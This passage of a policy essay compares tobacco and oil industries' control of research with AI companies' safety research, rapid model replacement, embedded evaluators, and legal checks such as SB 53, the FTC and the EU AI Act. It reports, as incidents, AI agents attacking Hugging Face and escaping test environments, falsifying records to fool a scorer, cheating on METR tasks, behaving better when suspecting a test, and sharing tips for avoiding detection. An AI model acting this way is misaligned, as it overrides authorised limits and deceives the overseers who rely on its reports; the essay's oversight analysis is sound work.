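The tobacco industry funded the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study to find evidence that an influential 1981 study linking passive smoking to lung cancer was flawed. A law firm that worked for cigarette companies managed the project, and an industry consultant published it under his name alone. The paper acknowledged money from tobacco companies but did not reveal who had run the research. One of the original Japanese investigators, who hadn't known of the publication, still had the data. He showed that the consultant had excluded results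 that did not fit his conclusion, and that the full data led to a different one. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* recommends that journals require authors to disclose the sponsor's part in conducting and writing a study as well as its funding, which would have revealed the law firm's role in this one.

A sponsor can also distort research by influencing which questions get studied, even if every paper is sound. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies founded in 1988, spent $11.2 million on peer-reviewed projects from 1989 to 1993. About 70% of those projects studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The centre spent another $4 million on projects chosen by its board of tobacco executives. Nearly two thirds of these concerned passive smoking, but most measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not whether it made them ill. The two programmes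 largely left out the question of illness, which could have hurt sales.

Honest research on the wrong questions can even create false leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry pays for studies of 200 harmless habits, and that each study has the usual 5% chance of finding a link with lung cancer by accident. The industry can expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

such links. In about half of them the habit will appear to cause cancer, which gives a publicist five alternatives to smoking without a single dishonest scientist.

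The evidence that AI research has a distorted agenda is stronger than the evidence that its results are distorted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The paper also found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright, and features that persuade people or make a product addictive.

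Some of this has an innocent explanation. Only the developers can study a model before its release, so it makes sense for them to specialise in that. Bias may have received less attention because newer problems seemed more urgent. But outsiders can't easily fill the gaps, because the companies also hold the records of how people use their products. A finding that a chatbot is addictive would also threaten revenue directly, while a company could keep selling its current product after finding that some future model might deceive its developers.

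Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They identified three neglected subjects and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study them. They were partly wrong about one, deliberately flawed models, on which Anthropic has since published a good deal. Another was the safety of many AI agents acting together. That subject proved important two years later, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although more research might not have prevented it.

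Companies can also narrow the research agenda by deciding what to release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Former researchers said it was especially reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than rivals' models. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. That December, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of that research. These accounts come mostly from unnamed staff, and outsiders can't check them because unreleased papers leave no public trace.

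### Five tests for sponsored research

The answers below compare the Council's special projects with OpenAI's safety research on its own models. They cover whether findings ever go against the sponsor, who can block publication, who chooses the research question, whether outsiders can repeat the work, and whether any result has changed a product release.

| Test | Council for Tobacco Research, special projects | OpenAI, safety research on its own models |
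|---|---|---|
| Do findings go against the sponsor? | Rarely, if ever; lawyers chose projects that would help the industry | Yes, including evidence that a model behaved better when it suspected a test |
| Who can block publication? | The industry's lawyers had a hand in releasing results | OpenAI |
| Who chooses the question? | The industry's lawyers | Mostly OpenAI, sometimes with partners such as Apollo Research |
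| Can outsiders repeat the work? | They could study smoking and disease for themselves | Partly, for released models; not for unreleased models or users' conversations |
| Did a result change a release? | No known case | Yes; OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests |

OpenAI does much better on the first and last tests. The last deserves more weight, because publishing an alarming paper costs a company much less than cancelling a launch. OpenAI has much the same power over research questions and publication as the tobacco lawyers had. There is much less evidence that it has abused that power, though its internal files are still private.

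The cigarette companies did worst on the tests that depended on their honesty, but the public learned the truth anyway because outsiders could do the research without them. OpenAI's record is more honest, but outsiders are less likely to find out if that changes. A sceptical reader therefore has more reason to trust the bad news OpenAI publishes than a tobacco company's good news, but very little reason to be reassured about subjects on which OpenAI has published nothing.

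The difference also affects what to do about a sponsor that fails. The 1998 tobacco settlement dissolved the Council and the indoor air centre, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the 2006 racketeering judgment barred American cigarette companies from re-creating them. Philip Morris had already tried something similar in 2000, when it started a research programme with a structure like the indoor air centre's. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had worked with the centre. Science lost little when the Council closed, because universities could study smoking with public money. If a court closed the safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, it would reduce the amount of biased research but leave nobody to study those companies' unreleased models.

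## Decades of exposure and models replaced within months

Outsiders took decades to learn what cigarette and oil companies had kept to themselves. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964, and the biggest cigarette companies settled with the states in 1998. In 2006, 56 years after the studies, a federal judge ruled that the industry had defrauded smokers. James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed senior managers on global warming in 1977. The company's early climate research became widely known only 38 years later, in 2015, when InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* published investigations of it.

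AI developers replace their models within months. If outsiders need even a few years to expose a false safety claim about a model, that model may already have been replaced, and the company can answer that the new one is different. Whether that answer works depends on what the claim was about.

### What the delay allowed

Cigarettes hardly changed while people were studying them. Manufacturers added filters and ventilation holes, but a smoker in 1990 took in much the same smoke as one in 1950, so evidence from one decade still applied in the next. Richard Doll could follow the same group of British doctors for 50 years. Exxon's projections also became stronger evidence over time, because each decade of warming added temperature data to check them against.

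Documents and witnesses from inside the tobacco and oil companies took years to emerge. Minnesota's lawsuit against the cigarette companies, which ended in 1998, made millions of pages of their files public. Victor DeNoble studied nicotine addiction in rats for Philip Morris until the company closed his laboratory in 1984, and a confidentiality agreement kept him quiet until he testified to Congress in 1994. InsideClimate News interviewed Exxon employees who had left the company long before and had little to lose by talking.

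Only part of the delay was unavoidable. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and nobody in 1982 could check a forecast for 2000. But DeNoble knew in 1984 most of what he told Congress ten years later. Cigarette companies also tried to slow governments down. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the companies lobbied for the mild one-line warning of 1966 and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet.

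Critics of AI companies can't count on a stable product or decades of data about one model, but they may get documents and witnesses much sooner. Emails that OpenAI's founders wrote between 2015 and 2018 came out in 2024, after Elon Musk sued the company. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson criticised their employers as they left, rather than after retiring.

### How long a model lasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and six more flagship models over the next 13 months, according to its *Changelog*. GPT-6.2 followed on November 17, 2026, according to endoflife.date, which tracks software versions. These eight releases came 28 to 98 days apart, with an average gap of 67 days.

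Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and September 2026, about 60 days apart on average. Most of those dates are estimates that assume each model came out one year before the earliest retirement date listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as was the case for models with known release dates. Google released its most capable models further apart, with 93 days between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and another 236 before Gemini 4 Argon, but it released four models in its cheaper Flash line within 106 days. A new version number doesn't always mean a very different model, so the products probably change more slowly than these gaps suggest.

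Companies usually go on selling a model for a while after they replace it.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 18, 2025 | March 9, 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 months |
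| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |

Some models last much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and scheduled its shutdown for October 2026. Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, have no retirement date because anyone with a copy can keep running them.

The table covers the services that software developers and researchers pay for, but people who use the ordinary apps lose access to models sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company can also change the model behind a name. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher whose experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash spanned that date would have tested two models under one name.

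### Weeks to test a model and a year to publish

According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. That comparison may exaggerate the decline. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published testing times that miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but never stated how long they had access.

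Later testing times on the list rise as well as fall. METR had a week to test GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks to test GPT-5 that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Most periods on the list are shorter than the 20 business days deemed appropriate for most serious risks under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies often don't publish testing times, so the list may not be typical.

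*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that with more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, repeat them and fix their mistakes. METR (2026) had this kind of trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the length of software task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and METR trusted neither number.

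Four weeks of outside testing would take up about two fifths of OpenAI's average gap between flagship releases, but a company can develop its next model while outsiders test the current one. A bigger problem is that testing just before a launch may come too late. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal test.

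Published research arrives much later. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,343 medical papers in which the newest model tested was typically 14.2 months old at publication, about as long as Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sale. A smaller audit of 40 records, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), found a typical age of about nine months. Gabashvili also examined 1,845 publications that tested language models. Among those from 2026 that tested a model with an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did.

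Journals are only partly to blame for the delay. Among articles with usable submission records that were published after a successor to the model they studied, about 81% were already out of date when the journal received them. Posting results online before submitting them to a journal would therefore help more than faster peer review.

A study can describe a model that its developer has already withdrawn. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it on October 28, 2025. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 172 biomedical papers that used the model. Of these, 57 appeared after the withdrawal, when readers could no longer repeat the tests through Anthropic.

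This was an unusually bad case. Across the 50 models that biomedical papers mentioned most, only 2.9% of mentions came after the model's retirement. Most papers describe models that are out of date but still on sale. They may not stay on sale for long, since about 42% of the mentions concerned a model that had been retired or would be within two years of publication. Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used a version of GPT-4o to read the papers' abstracts, and OpenAI has since scheduled that version for shutdown on its own platform in January 2027.

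Readers can easily miss how old the evidence is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, although the studies tested particular models. Readers can then blame a developer for a fault it has since fixed, or overlook worse faults in its newer models.

### What stays the same when the model changes

A finding about one model does lose force when a newer model replaces it. On September 3, 2026, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a new test based on the incident. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. Anyone who now cites the 48% figure as a reason to distrust OpenAI's best model is citing a result from an older model.

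The improvement may be real, although OpenAI designed the test and a model can pass one test while failing others. But the attack also raised the question of why OpenAI had run its agents without many of its usual safeguards. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't answer that question, and the company has to decide on safeguards again for every new model.

Much of what critics want to know about lasts longer than any model. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment research was supposed to cover four years. Anthropic's safety framework dates from September 2023, and some version of it has applied to every Claude model since. Developers still use training methods that grew out of the 2017 work on human feedback. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023, and Demis Hassabis has run DeepMind since 2010. Tracking a company's commitments therefore makes more sense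 than collecting faults in its old models.

Frequent releases even help with this, because each one is another chance to see whether the company kept its word. Imagine a developer that secretly skips a promised test before one launch in three, and outsiders who have a one-in-five chance of noticing each time. Any given launch then has a 1 in 15 chance of exposing the company. Over two launches the chance is about 13%, but over eight, as many as OpenAI's flagship releases in 15 months, it is

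1 − (14/15)⁸ ≈ 42%.

This works only if the commitment stays the same long enough. A company can revise its framework between launches, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, so a critic has to know which version applied on the day of each release.

### How quickly failures become public

AI failures sometimes come to light within days, far faster than anything the tobacco companies hid.

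| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images | From release on September 22, 2026 | September 25, 2026 | 3 days |
| The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 2026 | The break-in on July 16; OpenAI's part by July 24 | Days or weeks |
| A theft of internal messages from OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | More than a year |
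| Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats | Until 1984 | 1994 | At least 10 years |

OpenAI announced the image fault after fixing it, and asked customers to repeat their own tests. Hugging Face, as the victim, spoke up before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The hacker behind the theft got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of discussions about its technology. Executives told the staff in April 2023, but the public found out only when *The New York Times* reported it 15 months later. OpenAI had kept quiet partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. These few cases suggest that how quickly a problem becomes public depends less on the industry than on whether someone outside the company notices the harm.

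Outsiders can also warn about a model before its release. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, 13 days before OpenAI opened the model to developers. METR had detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The warning did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which became public about three weeks later and involved some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

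METR's speed also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

The known cases probably make AI companies look more open than they are. Those cases can't include failures that are still secret, and the industry is too young for any failure to have stayed hidden for decades.

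### What someone has to keep

An investigator checking a safety claim several years later needs the model, its test records and the policy that applied at the time.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily internally, which matters because outsiders know least about those. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full deprecation process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI does not appear to have made a comparable promise, though it may sell some customers continued access to a model after its shutdown date.

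Anthropic calls preserving old models a small, low-cost first step. It admits that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and it only hopes to make old models available again at some point. A stored model is useful to a court that can order the company to run it, but not to a university. Charnock and colleagues recommend lasting access to replaced models so that outsiders can repeat a test, which would make it harder for a company to publish only its best results.

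Test records need to identify the exact model version and settings. OpenAI lets developers use the label "chat-latest" for a current ChatGPT model, and it changed that model four times between May and October 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only about a fifth of full articles on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had turned the reasoning on, although this setting can greatly change the results. Leaving the only copy of a test with the model's developer is also risky. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for the dashboard where customers could run and store their own evaluations.

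Old policies are the easiest records to keep, because anyone can save a copy when a company publishes them. The internal documents that explain how the company applied those policies need legal protection, because outsiders can't save them.

Some rules already require companies to keep records. Developers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code agree to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. California's law lets developers black out sensitive passages in their published safety documents but requires them to keep the full text for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was more useful for checking tests, because it required developers to keep their results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. The governor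 later negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

The history of the oil industry suggests that ten years may be too short a time to keep records, even for a product that sells for only 14 months. Under a ten-year rule, Exxon could have discarded its 1982 projection in 1992, 23 years before the press investigations.

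## Checks that need neither an emissions count nor a record of victims

Keeping records helps only if somebody has the right to read them. In the tobacco cases, that right came from lawsuits over harm already done. Critics who doubt a developer's claim to be preventing a catastrophe have no victims to sue on behalf of and no emissions to measure. But some checks used in older industries require neither. For example, government examiners work inside large banks, and advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

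### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. They are to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Unlike testers who see a model only shortly before its release, an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed before the attack on Hugging Face that the company's monitoring system was off.

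Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, stations examiners at the largest American banks. Federal law entitles them to see a bank's books, and the agency can order the bank to change its practices. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or send them away. Most of what the examiners find stays confidential. Anthropic's evaluators, by contrast, are there at the company's invitation, and they can publish their findings but can't order the company to do anything.

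Even examiners with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR in October and named SecureBio as another evaluator. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, with access similar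 to that of its own risk assessment teams.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reports from outside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since. Anthropic had clearly expressed more confidence than its evidence supported, and METR was able to find this without a record of victims or a secret memo.

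METR had deeper access when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that well-informed outsiders had this doubt.

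### Who pays and who may publish

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture therefore has reason to keep Anthropic happy, both as a client and as a supplier. Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be better, but no such fund exists yet.

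Financial audits can fail, as they did at Enron. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the company and another $27 million for consulting work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be false. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no equivalent rule covers AI evaluators.

METR is in a better position. Donations fund it, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. But SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff also have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client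 would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

SE Gyges concludes that METR cannot check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR's two critical reviews are some evidence that it is not too close, though they can't show what a more distant evaluator would have added. The staffing problem is real but may shrink, since METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months. The most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and only a law or a binding contract would resolve it.

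The evaluators' right to publish also has limits. When Amodei made the commitment, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Under the arrangement with METR, Anthropic can't veto a finding, but it can remove information in sensitive categories agreed in advance, and it decides which information falls into them.

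The first big test came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because evidence about the speed of AI research is largely research secrets. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it have to trust METR's choice among them.

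METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. Evaluators who see more secrets may have to publish less of what persuaded them. Companies also have a legitimate reason to be cautious, because METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

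### What other developers have agreed to

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each developer is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

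The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

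An outside auditor is also a weaker check than an embedded evaluator. A company could probably satisfy the accord by having an auditor visit occasionally, and an auditor who reports to the company's board tells the public nothing. No signatory except Anthropic appears to have admitted evaluators permanently.

Some developers have accepted visits from outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March. These visits were useful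 but could not show how the companies behaved after the visitors left.

### What California makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers whether or not they invite outside evaluators. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

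The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Because a foreseeable risk is enough, the state doesn't have to wait for casualties.

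A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model covered by the law, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

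The rule on statements applies most directly to safety-washing. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption therefore doesn't protect an executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe but has no reasonable basis for saying so.

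Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes, at the rate Josh You estimates for the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a company had lied about safety might cost it far more than the fine.

The law's coverage may be a bigger problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Much of the law may not apply to such models. The legislators chose computing operations because they are easy to count, and the number of operations was probably a reasonable proxy for capability at the time.

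### Reporting incidents

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. But one item could cover a near miss, because it applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

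Whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify under the law is debatable. Nobody was hurt, and although some agents falsified records, apparently to fool the automated scorer, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a scorer is not a safety control. The state could reply that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. Because the law depends on near misses for its warnings, it should make clear whether incidents like this count.

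In an even harder case that Nolan mentions, researchers discovered that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for avoiding detection. This was a nuisance to the wiki's owners rather than an injury, but outsiders would have wanted that warning before July.

California also keeps the incident reports out of public records. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of them. This confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, but customers won't be able to use the summary to check a particular developer's claims.

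New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents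 without undue delay.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The companies may have a good defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts some research and some lawyers think the exemption covers internal testing. If those lawyers are right, the Commission can inspect the models the companies sell but not the tests from which the agents escaped.

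### Employees who report a danger

Employees can tell evaluators and regulators where to look. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

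If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief they reported, but doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch reports, might have qualified, but Jacob Coxon probably would not have, because he worked on the early stages of training models. The six METR evaluators at Anthropic don't appear to qualify either, because they are METR's employees. This part of the law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, which is how several earlier warnings reached the public.

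Other laws fill some of the gaps. California has long protected any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, federal law has also protected its staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee outside SB 53's definition still has little protection for reporting a practice that is reckless but legal.

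### Deception without proof of intent

A plaintiff in an ordinary fraud case has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that the speaker meant people to rely on it, and that someone relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Judge Kessler likewise had to find that the cigarette companies intended to defraud smokers, which is why their private memos mattered so much.

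The Federal Trade Commission doesn't need such memos to prove deception. Under the law that bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

1. A company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. Customers acting reasonably would be misled.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

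The FTC doesn't have to prove what the company knew or intended, because the law aims to protect customers rather than to punish liars. A customer who buys the wrong product is no better off if the seller made an honest mistake. The FTC also doesn't have to find anyone who was deceived or harmed. The Barclay cigarette case showed that even a literally true statement can be deceptive.

A related rule, which fits AI especially well, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a developer advertised that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the FTC could ask for the tests behind the claim. Without adequate tests, the claim would be deceptive even if nobody showed it to be false. The FTC took this approach in 2024 against Evolv, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported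 claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

This check has three weaknesses. Courts treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on, so a slogan is safer for a company than a precise promise. The claim also has to matter to customers, and someone choosing a chatbot to write emails may not care about the company's plans for superintelligence, though business customers who pay for a careful supplier are more likely to care. Finally, a first offence usually leads to an order to stop rather than a large fine. Breaking such an order can be expensive: Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order on privacy.

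Investors have a similar route under securities law. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, even innocent ones. Anthropic's shareholders would still need to have lost money to recover damages, so this check does require a kind of victim, but a fall in the share price would be enough.

### The FTC inquiry and the Public Citizen suit

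The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun that summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

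The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law by early December, but it can compel a company to hand over documents before anyone has sued. It could then compare what OpenAI told customers about its safeguards with what staff knew about the safeguards they had switched off. If the inquiry ends without a case, the public may never see the documents.

The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity.

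California's unfair competition law doesn't require proof of intent. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which would normally rule out a suit over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission. A nonprofit that does this may therefore be able to sue even if no customer has been harmed.

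The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that building frontier AI is unfair than to show deception, which requires only a statement and the evidence behind it. One test of unfairness that California courts use weighs the harm of a practice against its benefits, and nobody can put an agreed number on either for frontier AI. A judge asked to halt an industry would want more than a range of expert guesses, so the unfairness claim needs something close to the missing outcome measure.

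The suit could also discourage other executives from giving warnings. If a court treats an executive's warning as a reason to shut the company down, lawyers will advise against giving one, much as fear of lawsuits helped keep tobacco companies from admitting the truth about nicotine. A deception case would instead encourage a company to describe its risks accurately, because that would be its safest course.

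### Making "we put safety first" checkable

"We put safety first" is very hard to disprove. A company that delays a launch by a week can cite the delay as proof, and one that doesn't can say that the tests went well. Suppose the company instead promises the following:

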